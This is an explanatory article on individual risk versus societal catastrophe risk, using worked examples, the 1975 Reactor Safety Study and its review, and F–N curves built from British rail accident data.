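# Individual Risk and Societal Catastrophe Risk in Comparisons of Hazards

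## The same deaths counted per person and per event

Individual risk and societal risk are the two standard measures of a hazard's threat to human life. Engineers and regulators calculate them for chemical plants, airports, tunnels and sea dikes. *Individual risk* is the probability per year that a given hazard kills one specified or typical person. *Societal risk*, also called group risk, is the relation between the number of people killed in a single event and how often such events are expected. A hazard that kills people one at a time can have the same individual risk as one that kills a whole town at once, so a comparison that gives only individual risk does not show which hazard could cause a catastrophe.

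*Expected fatalities*, or potential loss of life (PLL), is the long-run average number of deaths per year from a hazard. *Correlated deaths* are deaths that share one cause, so that if one person dies, many others probably die too. For example, the deaths of two neighbours who drown when a dike breaks are correlated, while the deaths of two drivers who crash on different roads in different months are independent.

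Analysts have interpreted the phrase "specified or typical person" in different ways. Jonkman's doctoral thesis from Delft, *Loss of life estimation in flood risk assessment* (2007), collects the definitions. Dutch rules for hazardous industry assume an imaginary average person who is unprotected and stays at one spot all year. Individual risk is then a property of the spot, and analysts can map it as contour lines. Other definitions account for the hours people actually spend there, or take the highest risk that anyone faces. The average individual risk divides expected fatalities by the number of people exposed. This is the figure usually quoted for smoking, driving or mountain climbing, but Jonkman points out that it describes the group, since no actual person need face the average risk.

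Societal risk is hard to reduce to one figure because it covers a range of event sizes, each with its own frequency. It is usually shown as an F–N curve, which plots how often events kill N or more people. Some practitioners use a single figure anyway. In *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues (2018) try to clear up confusions of this kind among safety engineers, and they note that potential loss of life (PLL) is often used as a synonym for societal risk. Yet they also calculate societal risk by multiplying the number of deaths in an event by its frequency. By that measure, one death every ten years and 10,000 deaths every 100,000 years have the same societal risk, so the term no longer makes the distinction it was coined to make. The product is better called expected fatalities.

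### Why the two counts give the same total

Add up the individual risks of everyone whom a hazard can reach, and the sum is the expected fatalities. Add up frequency times deaths over all the events that the hazard can produce, and the sum is the same number. The reason is simple bookkeeping. Imagine a table with a row for each person and a column for each possible event. Let fⱼ be the yearly frequency of event j, and let qᵢⱼ be the probability that event j, if it happens, kills person i. Each cell of the table holds fⱼ × qᵢⱼ. The total of row i is that person's individual risk, IRᵢ. The total of column j is fⱼ × nⱼ, where nⱼ is the average number of deaths in event j. Whether one adds the rows first or the columns first, the grand total E(N), the expected fatalities, comes out the same:

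Σᵢ IRᵢ = Σᵢ Σⱼ fⱼ qᵢⱼ = Σⱼ fⱼ nⱼ = E(N)

The argument assumes that the events are rare, so that their yearly frequency and yearly probability are nearly equal. It holds whether or not the deaths are independent, because correlation between deaths changes how they are spread across years but not the yearly average.

Jonkman proves the same identity for a continuous map, where population density replaces the list of persons. He also gives an example that can be used to check it. Three groups of 100 people live where the individual risk is 1 in 10,000, 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a million per year. In one version, the hazard is a chemical installation with a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year. The accident reaches all three groups at once and kills everyone in the nearest group, a tenth of the middle group and a hundredth of the farthest, for a total of 111 deaths. In the other version,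 the hazard is an aircraft crash, which hits only one group and kills all 100 of its members. The more distant groups are less likely to be hit, and the yearly probability of a crash on any of the three is 1.11 in 10,000. The expected number of deaths per year is 111 × 0.0001 = 0.0111 for the installation and 100 × 0.000111 = 0.0111 for the aircraft, which is also the sum of the individual risks of the 300 people. The map of individual risk is the same in both versions, although the installation accident kills 111 people and the aircraft crash kills 100 but is slightly more likely.

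In real risk studies, the totals counted per person and per event often differ. Jonkman reports a 1996 comparison of hazardous installations in the Netherlands in which some of the totals differed by orders of magnitude. This was partly because the individual risk calculation assumed an unprotected person, while the societal risk calculation accounted for the shelter of buildings. The totals must agree when the assumptions do, so comparing them is an easy way to detect inconsistent assumptions.

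### A town of 10,000 people

Suppose two hazards each give everyone in a town of 10,000 people an individual risk of death of 1 in 100,000 per year. Hazard A causes independent deaths, as falls on the stairs do. Hazard B kills either everyone in the town at once or no one. For either hazard, the sum over persons is 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1 expected deaths per year. For hazard B, the sum over events has one term, 0.00001 × 10,000, which is also 0.1.

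The two cases differ in their standard deviation, which measures how far a year's death toll typically lies from the average. Jonkman gives formulas for both. If N people each die independently with probability p, the number of deaths follows the binomial distribution and its standard deviation is √(Np(1 − p)), or about 0.32 for the town. If everyone dies with probability p and otherwise nobody does, the standard deviation is N√(p(1 − p)), which is about 10,000 × 0.00316, or 32. The second figure is larger by a factor of √N, which is 100 here.

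| | Hazard A: independent deaths | Hazard B: one event kills all |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Expected fatalities per year | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Standard deviation | about 0.32 | about 32 |
| Chance of at least one death in a year | 9.5% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of ten or more deaths in a year | about 1 in 40 quadrillion | 1 in 100,000 |
| Chance of 10,000 deaths in a year | 1 in 10^50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

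The 9.5% is 1 − 0.99999^10,000, which is one minus the chance that all 10,000 residents survive the year. It is slightly below 10% because two or more people die in about one year in 200. Under hazard A, ten people would have to die independently in the same year for the toll to reach ten, which practically never happens. Under hazard B, the chances of at least one death, at least ten deaths and 10,000 deaths are equal, because a single event kills all the residents.

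A resident cannot tell from her own odds which hazard she lives with, but the two hazards affect the town as a whole very differently. Hazard A kills about ten people in a century, spread over the years. Under hazard B, there is a 99.9% chance that a century passes without a single death, and the average of 0.1 deaths per year only becomes visible over a span much longer than any town has existed. Even the standard deviation, about 32 deaths per year, describes B poorly, because the toll in any year is either zero or 10,000. It shows that annual tolls vary widely, but one has to look at the events themselves to see how.

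Most hazards lie somewhere between A and B. Jonkman, borrowing from the theory of structures, treats each person as an element that has a *resistance* and is exposed to a *load*, such as a depth of water or a dose of toxic gas. Deaths are strongly correlated when everybody receives the same load and the load varies much more than people's resistance. In his example, two people each have about a 10% chance of dying. The chance that both die is about 1% if their deaths are independent and about 10% if they are fully dependent. The expected number of deaths is 0.2 either way.

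He also works out an explosion in a tunnel with 100 people inside, strong enough to kill each of them with a probability of 0.4. The average toll is 40 whether people survive independently or all live or die together, but the standard deviation is 4.9 in the first case and 49 in the second. The figure of 4.9 assumes that the explosion has happened. Seen from the start of the year, the deaths in the tunnel are correlated in both cases, unlike those from hazard A, because there are none without the explosion.

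Events can be correlated, just as the deaths of different people can. Much of the Netherlands consists of dike rings, low-lying areas each enclosed by its own line of flood defences. Jonkman, Jongejan and colleagues report in *New Safety Standards for Coastal Flood Defences in the Netherlands* that the 1953 flood broke through in about 140 places and flooded around ten of the present dike rings. An analyst who treats each ring as a separate hazard gets the individual risks right but underestimates the size of the largest disasters.

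### Why neither measure can be recovered from the other

Hazards A and B show that equal individual risks can come with very different death tolls. *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* (Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich, 2017) shows that, for two people with fixed individual risks, a higher correlation between their deaths always means a higher chance that both die and a larger variance (the square of the standard deviation) in the number of deaths. In one of its examples, the individual risks are 1/2 and 1/4, and the chance that both people die can be anywhere from zero to 1/4, depending on how their fates are linked. For larger groups, the paper proves that the most catastrophic arrangement is the one in which deaths coincide as far as the individual risks permit, as they do for the town under hazard B. An individual risk of 1 in 100,000 for everyone is compatible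 with anything from hazard B to a hazard that never kills more than one resident in a year.

The mildest hazard also shows why the reverse inference, from the record of events to individual risk, fails. Suppose it kills exactly one resident in one year out of ten, on average. If all 10,000 residents are equally likely to be the victim, each has an annual risk of 1 in 100,000. If the hazard is a faulty tank beside a house where one person lives, that person has an annual risk of 1 in 10 and everyone else has none. The record of events is the same in both cases, and so is the average individual risk of 1 in 100,000, so neither shows whether one person bears all the risk.

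In a numerical example from Bernard and colleagues, two people have independent risks of death of 1/2 and 1/4. The probability of no deaths is 3/8, of one death 4/8, and of two deaths 1/8. These probabilities are the same if each person has a risk of 3/8 and their deaths are slightly negatively correlated.

Individual risk is given by the row totals in the table of persons and events, so it doesn't show which deaths belong to the same event. Societal risk describes the sizes and frequencies of the events but not who dies in them. The two measures share only the grand total, expected fatalities, which shows neither who dies nor which deaths occur together.

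### What each measure is for

TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an online engineering textbook, treats limits on individual risk as a matter of equity, because they stop a plant or an airport from exposing the people who live nearby to a disproportionate share of danger. Societal risk is used to limit large accidents. Jonkman and colleagues explain why a limit on individual risk can't do this. The contour on the map shows where a single person would be in too much danger, but the cloud from one bad accident can spread far beyond it and kill thousands of people at once, even though each of them is at very low risk.

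TU Delft gives the example of a car whose technical faults cause a death with a probability of 1 in 100,000 per car per year. With 1,000 such cars on the road, the expected number of deaths is 0.01 per year, and with 10 million it is 100, but the risk to the individual is the same. The example shows the difference between a person's risk and a nation's total well, but it is less suited to societal risk as defined above, because the hundred deaths would still occur in separate crashes. Having ten million cars makes hazard A bigger without turning it into hazard B, unless one fault, say in shared software, makes them all fail on the same day.

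Treating individual and societal risk as interchangeable leads to errors in plant design. Stanley and colleagues quote engineers who reason that if a risk of 1 in 100,000 is tolerable for one person, then 1 in a million must be the tolerable risk for ten. But each of the ten is owed the same protection as one person alone, so the individual limit stays at 1 in 100,000. If accidents that kill ten people should be rarer than accidents that kill one, that requires a limit on societal risk, which applies to events rather than to each person.

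The two aims can also conflict. Ralph Keeney proved in 1980 that as long as individual risks are independent, spreading them more evenly always makes the distribution of deaths more catastrophic. For example, if two people have independent risks of 1/2 and 1/4, the probability that both die is 12.5%. If each instead has an independent risk of 3/8, the expected number of deaths stays at 0.75, but the probability that both die rises to 14.1%. Bernard and colleagues show that the conflict is not inevitable if the correlation between risks can change too. If the fairer arrangement also ensures that the two people never die together, it is less catastrophic as well. A regulator who cares about both aims therefore has to consider both kinds of risk. In *HID's approach to ALARP decisions* (ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable"), Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) tells its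 inspectors to consider individual and societal risk separately. If either one shows a safety measure to be reasonably practicable, the company must carry it out.

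## What a table of yearly death risks leaves out

Comparisons of hazards that reach the public usually give only individual risk. Most take the number of deaths from a hazard, modeled where there are too few to count, divide it by a population and a number of years, and rank the result beside the risk of dying in a car. A much-disputed example is a table in the executive summary of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400.

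The US Atomic Energy Commission began the study in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. About 50 commercial plants were running, and none had had an accident that released a significant amount of radioactivity, so his team could not estimate the risk from past accidents. Instead they drew event trees, which start from a failure such as a burst pipe and branch at each safety system according to whether it works. They also drew fault trees, which trace a system's failure back to the broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. They used the probabilities along the branches to estimate that a reactor's core had a 1 in 20,000 chance of melting each year. They then used a computer to calculate how many people would die under 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and exposed population.

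The executive summary compares reactors with other hazards by individual risk in one table and by the size of events in another. Some of the rows appear side by side here. The last row is for 100 reactors, the number the team expected to be operating by about 1980.

| Hazard | Deaths per year | Individual chance of death per year | Event killing 100 or more | Event killing 1,000 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
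| Motor vehicles | 55,791 | 1 in 4,000 | not given | not given |
| Falls | 17,827 | 1 in 10,000 | not given | not given |
| Fires | 7,451 | 1 in 25,000 | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Air travel | 1,778 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Tornadoes | 91 | 1 in 2,500,000 | 1 in 5 years | very small |
| Hurricanes | 93 | 1 in 2,500,000 | 1 in 5 years | 1 in 25 years |
| 100 nuclear reactors | not given | 1 in 5,000,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

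Individual risks don't show how often a hazard kills many people at once. Tornadoes and hurricanes have the same individual risk and cause almost the same number of deaths, but a hurricane kills 1,000 people about once in 25 years, while a tornado practically never kills that many.

Reactors' safety advantage over air travel also depends on which risk is compared. Reactors are 50,000 times safer by individual risk, but only 500 times safer by the chance of an event that kills 1,000 people.

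Rasmussen's team also plotted curves of the frequency of events against the number of deaths, and concluded from them that non-nuclear events were about 10,000 times more likely than reactors to kill large numbers of people. Cars, which head the table of individual risks, are missing from these curves. According to a note, the data were not available, and cars kill about 50,000 people a year. Cars are the usual comparison for individual risk, but they could not be used here to judge the risk of a catastrophe.

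### What each step discards

The figure of 1 in 5 billion for reactors covers only people who die within about a year of an accident. The team chose this limit because the other hazards in the comparison also kill quickly. But radiation can cause cancer decades later, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary has estimates for that too. An accident with a chance of 1 in a million per reactor per year would cause about 170 extra cancers annually for a few decades, or some 5,000 over 30 years. At the same probability, fewer than ten people would die early. The extra cancers would be just as real as the early deaths, though, as the team pointed out, they would be hard to detect among the 17,000 cancers that the exposed population would get each year anyway.

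Elsewhere, the summary gives an expected toll from 100 reactors of two deaths per year among the 15 million people who live within 25 miles of a site. That is an individual risk of 1 in 7.5 million, nearly 700 times the figure in the table. The summary does not explain the difference. The most likely reason is that the two deaths include later cancers.

The figures also have different sources. The risk for cars is calculated from counted deaths, so the next year's count would expose a bad error, whereas the risk for reactors is a modelled probability that could be a hundred times too low without decades of operation revealing the mistake. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes an earlier estimate, published by the Atomic Energy Commission in 1957. That report put the toll of a severe accident at 3,400 deaths and, based on a poll of experts, its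 probability at around 1 in a million per reactor per year. It also conceded that nobody would ever know the exact probability. Rasmussen's worst case was 3,300 deaths, with a probability of about 1 in a billion. Although reactors had grown much larger in the meantime, the estimated worst toll had hardly changed and its estimated probability had fallen a thousandfold, with neither probability drawn from a record of accidents.

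Dividing deaths by a population gives an average, which doesn't show who is exposed. The air travel figure is averaged over all Americans, including those who never fly, while the reactor figure applies to people living near a reactor. The table doesn't indicate that these two rows describe different groups.

*Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978) quotes John Maynard Keynes's example of how an average can mislead. The naturalist Buffon had argued that a probability of 1 in 10,000 is negligible, because it is the chance that a man of 56 dies within a day, and men of 56 do not worry about it. Keynes objected that such a man ignores the figure because he knows he is in good health. The man would not be so calm if a lottery were held to choose an immediate victim and his name were on one of the 10,000 tickets.

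A yearly average spreads the deaths from a rare disaster over many years, as it did for hazard B in the town of 10,000. A hurricane that kills 1,000 people once in 25 years adds 40 deaths to the annual average, the same as 40 accidents a year that each kill one person.

Ranking the results beside car travel treats all deaths as interchangeable. Emergency services still work after a car crash, but a large disaster may fill or destroy the hospitals, so that people die of injuries they would otherwise have survived. Rasmussen's team assumed that the authorities would evacuate people from the path of the radioactivity, as they had done in past non-nuclear emergencies. This is reasonable for one accident in an intact country, but a reader of the figure "1 in 5 billion" cannot see that it depends on this assumption. The table also leaves out damage other than deaths. The team's largest accident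 would force people to leave 290 square miles, and the worst property damage would be about $14 billion.

### Faults in the estimates

In 1977, after Congressman Morris Udall expressed misgivings about the study and especially its executive summary, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission appointed a panel to review it. Harold Lewis of the University of California at Santa Barbara chaired the panel, whose seven members included earlier critics of the study as well as defenders. They called the study a conscientious and honest effort and judged its method of event trees and fault trees to be sound. But they could not tell whether its estimate of the probability of a core melt was too high or too low, and they were certain that Rasmussen's team had understated the range of error.

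One reason was the treatment of common-cause failures, in which a single event disables several parts at once. Suppose an accident requires three safety devices to fail, and each fails one time in 100. If the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in a million. If a fire can destroy all three, the chance that they all fail may be close to the chance of the fire. Wrongly assuming independence makes joint failure look far too rare, as it does with the deaths of neighbours in a flood.

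Lewis's panel gave earthquakes as an example. Rasmussen's team had concluded that earthquakes add little to the total risk, partly because two or more safety systems would have to fail. The panel objected that an earthquake shakes the whole plant and can make unrelated systems fail together. It also discussed a fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant, where the builders had broken the rules for keeping the cables of redundant safety systems apart. Rasmussen's team had sometimes tried to allow for common causes, but its method could be crude. To estimate how often a reactor fails to shut down on demand, the team took the geometric mean of two bounds a factor of a million apart, a practice the panel called "most deplorable".

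Other errors probably made the estimates too high. Operators can improvise in an emergency, as they did at Browns Ferry, but the event trees took little account of this. Cautious habits from reactor licensing also influenced the choice of uncertain values. The panel could not weigh these errors against the ones that made the estimates too low. In an interview for The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, Lewis said he had no reason to believe that Rasmussen's team had overstated or understated the risk, only that they had greatly understated the uncertainty.

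*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety* disputes this verdict. It sets the panel's findings beside earlier reviews by the power industry's Electric Power Research Institute, and argues that the numbers were at worst too low by a factor of less than four, and were more likely too high. The operating record was too short to settle the dispute. By 1978, the largest commercial reactors had run for some 300 reactor-years without a core melt. From that record, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of core melts is below about 1 in 100 per reactor per year, a limit 200 times the rate that Rasmussen's team had estimated.

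### Faults in the comparison

Lewis's panel also had objections that would stand even if every probability in the study were right. The panel wrote that the executive summary, which was meant for the public, had "a generally soothing tone". The summary compared early deaths from reactors with deaths from cars, air travel, electrocution and hurricanes, although each has a different mix of risks and benefits. Reviewers of the draft had often asked the study team to label the reactor figures "early fatalities" instead of "fatalities", but the team had not responded. The panel agreed that one should not simply add later cancers to early deaths, but thought it equally wrong to leave them out.

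For hazards such as fires and explosions, the curves are based on experience for smaller events and on extrapolation for the largest. Several reviewers had asked the team to correct the marking of where one ends and the other begins, but the team did not do this either, so readers could mistake projections for recorded events.

Lewis and colleagues also distinguished the size of a risk from its acceptability. Rasmussen's team had expressly declined to judge whether nuclear risks were acceptable, but the panel thought the team's presentation of the comparisons implied that they were. Whether people should accept reactors also depends on matters such as radioactive waste, cost and the spread of nuclear weapons, which a figure for early deaths from accidents does not include.

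The commission accepted the findings. In January 1979, its chairman sent Congress a policy statement (Hendrie, 1979) in which the commission withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable. Three years earlier, it had praised the study as realistic and objective in a press release that quoted the figure of 1 in 5 billion. From then on, the staff could send out the study only with the panel's report. When they compared nuclear risks with others, they had to indicate the wide uncertainty and mention how difficult it is to be confident in estimates far below what experience can confirm.

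These conditions mostly address faults in the estimates. They would still allow someone to set early deaths near reactors beside the national average for cars, as long as the error range was included. The commission also told its staff to keep using the method where the data were good enough. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Reactor Safety Study*, a history of the episode, the public disavowal seemed to have made the work irrelevant until a major reactor accident made it relevant again. That accident was the partial core melt at Three Mile Island, ten weeks after the policy statement. It involved a small coolant leak and human error, both of which Rasmussen's team had identified as important contributors to the risk.

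### Gas explosions in Britain

A comparison can rest on counted deaths and still miss what worries people. According to a written answer in the UK Parliament, explosions of piped gas killed between 12 and 41 people a year in Great Britain from 1981 to 1988, or 26 on average. In a population of about 55 million, that is an individual risk of roughly 1 in 2 million per year. (Even these counts need care, because deaths fell from 27 to 12 in the year when the reporting rules changed.)

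HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) describes an individual risk of 1 in a million per year as very low and lists the use of gas among the risks that people accept for its benefits. Yet gas explosions at Putney in London and Rutherglen near Glasgow in 1985 profoundly influenced how the Health and Safety Commission, the gas industry's new safety regulator, approached the industry. People can accept the risk of using gas and still expect the authorities to act after an explosion.

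HSE observes that a hazard can pose a low average risk to each person and still pose a total risk that society will not accept, as the political response to a single event such as a railway disaster shows. Concern can also arise because a hazard falls unfairly on children or the elderly, which an average hides too. How much of the concern is due to many people dying at once, known as scale aversion, is disputed, and the record of gas deaths is not enough to settle it.

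### When the comparison is sound

A table of yearly risks is informative for deaths that are frequent, independent and well recorded. If the 55,791 deaths on American roads were all independent, chance alone would typically move the annual total by about 240, or less than half a percent. One year's count would then be a good guide to the next, and the average would not hide the risk of a rare catastrophe. HSE similarly holds that its staff can usually concentrate on individual risk for ordinary workplace hazards, where the danger is familiar and people generally believe it is well controlled.

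Part of the fear of rare disasters may also come from unfamiliarity. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, argued that people tolerate the risks they are used to and fear new ones (Broad and Metz, *AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*, September 2026). He said people drive more often than they fly, so they think of airlines as dangerous compared with cars, "when they're really not". A table can correct this mistake because driving and flying both have long records of deaths.

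Hammitt's example works best for a traveller choosing between a car and a plane. She needs to know her own chance of dying on the trip, which doesn't depend on whether 100 other passengers would die with her. Even for her, a risk per journey or per mile would be more useful than a risk per year, because Americans spend far more time in cars than in planes and annual figures mix the danger of each with how much people use it. An emergency planner at the airport, however, needs to know how many people a single crash could kill. Unfamiliarity also can't explain all public concern, because gas had been in British homes for more than a century when the explosions of 1985 changed the regulator's approach. Broad and Metz report that Hammitt sees the same unfamiliarity behind the fear of artificial intelligence, which has no comparable record of deaths to check the fear against.

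Comparing hazards by individual risk is sound if the question is about one person's danger and if both figures are based on enough separate deaths to be stable, count the same kinds of death, and cover comparable groups of people. A comparison of cars and falls meets these conditions. A comparison of tornadoes and hurricanes meets them for a householder who wants to know her average risk over many years, but not for a government deciding how many hospital beds to keep in reserve. The 1975 comparison of cars and reactors did not meet them, because the figure for cars was a count of deaths across the whole country, while the figure for reactors was a modeled estimate of early deaths among people living nearby.

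## How an F–N curve is built and read

The table in the 1975 reactor study gave the frequency of disasters at only two sizes. An F–N curve covers every size by plotting F, the yearly frequency of events that kill N or more people, against N, with logarithmic scales on both axes.

Engineers often call the graph a Farmer diagram, after the British nuclear expert F. R. Farmer. In the 1960s, regulators judged a reactor by whether it could withstand a set list of "design basis accidents". According to the American Nuclear Society's history, Farmer thought this arbitrary, and in 1967 he proposed analysing a whole spectrum of accidents, each with its own probability and consequences. To guide the design and siting of reactors, he drew a line on a graph of probability against the release of radioactive iodine-131. The larger the release, the rarer it had to be. His line was an early example of a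 limit line, above which a regulator treats the risk as too high.

Farmer's line differs from an F–N curve in two ways. First, it applies to releases of radioactivity, so Beattie (1975), in *Rationale of Reactor Site Selection for Public Safety*, had to work out what risk to a member of the public it implied. Second, it is not cumulative. Munera and Yadigaroglu (1986), in *On Farmer's Line, Probability Density Functions, and Overall Risk*, showed that it is a probability density, which describes how likely accidents of about a given size are. An F–N curve describes how likely accidents of that size or larger are. The area under Farmer's line is therefore proportional to a probability, while the area under a cumulative curve is generally proportional to an expected value, such as deaths per year. Francis Claude of the Université Paris-Est complains that most users have kept Farmer's diagram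 but dropped key stages of his analysis.

### From a list of accidents to a curve

To build an F–N curve, an analyst lists the possible accidents and estimates how often each would occur and how many people it would kill. She sorts them by number of deaths and adds up their frequencies, starting with the deadliest, so that each running total includes all accidents at least as deadly. She then plots these totals against the number of deaths.

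Take an imaginary plant with four possible accidents:

| Deaths in the accident | Frequency of this accident per year | F: frequency of accidents this large or larger | Frequency × deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00001 | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 0.0001 | 0.00011 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.00111 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01111 | 0.01 |

The result is a staircase. From 11 to 100 deaths, F stays at 0.00011, because the only accidents at this plant that kill at least 11 people are the two that kill 100 or 1,000. Beyond 1,000 deaths, F is zero. A logarithmic axis has no zero, so the line stops there.

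The last column adds up to 0.04 expected deaths per year. The curve gives the same number if one adds F over every value of N from 1 to 1,000. F is 0.01111 for one value of N, 0.00111 for the next nine, 0.00011 for the next 90 and 0.00001 for the last 900:

0.01111 + 9 × 0.00111 + 90 × 0.00011 + 900 × 0.00001 = 0.04

The two sums agree because an accident that kills ten people is included in each of F(1) through F(10), so it is counted once for each death. Engineers call this sum the area under the curve. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, another chapter of the engineering textbook, gives a smaller example. One accident kills ten people with a probability of 1 in 100 per year, another kills 100 with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per year, and the area is 0.2 deaths per year.

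TU Delft defines the curve slightly differently, as the probability of *more than* n deaths. The two definitions give different values at the edge of a step. For the imaginary plant, the frequency of accidents that kill 1,000 or more people is 0.00001, but the frequency of accidents that kill more than 1,000 is zero. The horizontal axis can also show financial damage instead of deaths, and the graph is then called an F–D curve.

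Adding the frequencies keeps the curve from depending on how finely the analyst divides her list of accidents. Suppose she splits the accident that kills ten people into ten versions, one for each of ten identical tanks, each with a frequency of 0.0001. If she plotted every accident as a separate point, each new point would lie at a tenth of the original frequency, although the plant is no safer. The cumulative curve would stay the same. A risk matrix, a grid that places each accident in a cell according to its probability and consequences, has the same weakness as separate points. TU Delft notes that such grids generally ignore the combined effect of several possible accidents.

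### Slope

On logarithmic axes, the slope of an F–N curve shows how quickly F falls as N grows. The imaginary plant's curve has a slope of about −1, so F falls roughly tenfold when N grows tenfold. Each of the plant's accidents contributes 0.01 expected deaths, and equal contributions are typical of that slope. The largest events contribute most of the expected deaths if a curve is flatter, and the small ones do if it is steeper.

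Between 100 and 1,000 deaths, the slopes calculated from the table in the 1975 reactor study are −0.7 for hurricanes, −1.5 for fires and −3 for air travel. Hurricanes that kill 1,000 people are only five times rarer than those that kill 100. For air travel the ratio is a thousand, presumably because an airliner of the time carried a few hundred people and could kill 1,000 only by hitting a crowd on the ground or another full aircraft.

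The two hazards in the town of 10,000 are the extreme cases. Hazard A kills one person per event, so its curve is a single point at N = 1 and F = 0.1 per year. Hazard B's curve is a flat line at F = 0.00001 per year from N = 1 to N = 10,000. The area under both curves is the same, 0.1 deaths per year.

### Mistakes in reading the curve

At N = 1, hazard B's curve shows the frequency of the event that kills everyone, once in 100,000 years, because F counts all events that kill N or more people. A reader who takes F for the frequency of events that kill exactly N people would wrongly conclude that hazard B kills exactly one person once in 100,000 years, which it never does.

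An F–N curve also never rises, whatever the hazard, because F is cumulative. Suppose a plant has two possible accidents, one that kills one person, with a frequency of 0.00001 per year, and one that kills 100, with a frequency of 0.001 per year. The larger accident is a hundred times more frequent, but the curve still falls slightly, from 0.00101 to 0.001. London Reconnections' *Transport vs other catastrophic risks*, a republished explainer, attributes the rarity of large accidents to society's efforts to prevent them. That may be right, but a curve's downward slope is no evidence for it. The explainer also places accidents with many deaths on the left of the curve, although N increases to the right.

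An F–N curve needs logarithmic axes because its values span such a wide range. If F(1) for the imaginary plant were 10 centimetres high on an ordinary scale, F(1,000) would be less than a tenth of a millimetre high. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios, so large differences look small. If a factor of ten takes up two centimetres, a curve with twice the frequency of another lies only six millimetres above it, though it may mean twice as many deaths.

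The area under the line is just as hard to judge by eye, as London Reconnections points out. In the example, the values of N from 101 to 1,000 make up nine tenths of the values in the sum but only a third of the graph's width. The printed area under hazard B's line looks large and hazard A's single point has no visible area, yet the two hazards have equal expected deaths.

### A curve from recorded train accidents

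Andrew Evans, a statistician of transport safety at Imperial College London, has drawn F–N curves from accident records. HSE's *Transport fatal accidents and FN-curves* uses such curves to compare rail, road and air accidents from 1967 to 2001. *Fatal Train Accidents on Britain's Main Line Railways* (Evans 2020) lists the accidents up to 2019 by the number of people they killed. A reader can construct two curves from its figures, one for train collisions, derailments and overruns (in which a train runs into the buffers), and the other for collisions between trains and road vehicles, mostly at level crossings.

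| N | Train accidents with N or more deaths, 1967–2019 | Per year | Collisions with road vehicles with N or more deaths, 1967–2019 | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81 | 1.53 | 196 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 44 | 0.83 | 38 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 18 | 0.34 | 5 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.09 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 31 | 3 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |

Between 1 and 10 deaths, the slope is about −1.2 for train accidents and −2 for collisions with road vehicles. Train accidents killed 321 people, 43% of them in the five accidents with ten or more deaths. Of the 273 people killed in collisions with road vehicles, 8% died in a collision that killed ten or more.

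The two curves cross. Fatal collisions with road vehicles are more than twice as frequent as fatal train accidents, but train accidents that kill two or more people are more frequent than collisions that do. We therefore can't rank the two by the usual rule that a lower curve means a safer activity.

Treating F as the frequency of a single accident size overstates the total number of deaths. In the train data, multiplying each recorded size by the number of accidents that large or larger and adding up the results gives 948 deaths, almost three times the true total.

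Recorded curves depend on what the analyst counts. At Great Heck in 2001, a car left a motorway and came to rest on the railway, where a passenger train hit it and then collided with a freight train, killing ten people. Evans counts this as a collision with a road vehicle, but in the rail industry's own risk model, such accidents count as derailments. If he did the same, the number of accidents with ten or more deaths would rise from five to six in the group that includes derailments and fall from two to one for collisions with road vehicles. The curves also leave out pedestrians and cyclists hit by trains at level crossings. Five of them died in 2018 and 2019, each in a separate accident. Evans (2013) points out in an international comparison that most railway casualties are of this "more mundane" kind, so a curve for everyone killed on the railway would start much higher on the left.

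Even a complete record describes past risk, which may differ from current risk. There were 25 fatal train accidents from 1967 to 1971 and none between February 2007 and the end of 2019. Evans estimates that the rate per train-kilometre fell by 7.4% a year. He puts the average for 2019 at 0.17 fatal accidents a year, about a ninth of the average for the whole period. The average number of deaths per accident showed no clear trend. If the mix of small and large accidents has stayed the same, the whole curve has moved down by a factor of about nine without changing shape. At the 2019 rate, an accident with ten or more deaths would then be expected about once in 90 years, compared with once in 11 years according to the full record.

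### Curves for disasters that have not happened

If a plant has no record of disasters, the analyst has to model them, as Rasmussen's team did for reactors. The Hong Kong Environmental Protection Department's *Societal Risk Curve* (2007), for a planned disinfection plant at a sewage works, has a curve for each of six events and one for their total. The horizontal axis goes up to 10,000 deaths, and the vertical axis goes down to one event in a billion years.

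The list of scenarios can become very long. Pattenden's *Societal Risk Assessment* (2011) describes military explosives stores with many possible explosions and many groups of people around them, all of which change over time. An explosion near a workplace kills more people during working hours than at night, so the same explosion must be listed more than once. HSE's *Development of an intermediate societal risk methodology* was an attempt to specify a quicker tool for cases where a full curve would take too much work.

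Sometimes the analyst has to assume the shape of the curve as well. *The use of individual and societal risk criteria*, a study of Dutch flood policy, estimates curves for all the country's dike rings at a time when detailed analyses existed for only a few. It assumes that every flood kills at least one person and that the number of deaths in a flood follows an exponential distribution:

F(n) = P × e^(−n/μ)

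Here P is the yearly probability of a flood and μ is the average number of deaths per flood. The value of μ is the dike ring's population multiplied by the share living in the part that floods, the share not evacuated, and the share of those exposed who die. The study sets this last share at 1% on the coast, where floods come with little warning, and at 0.5% along the rivers.

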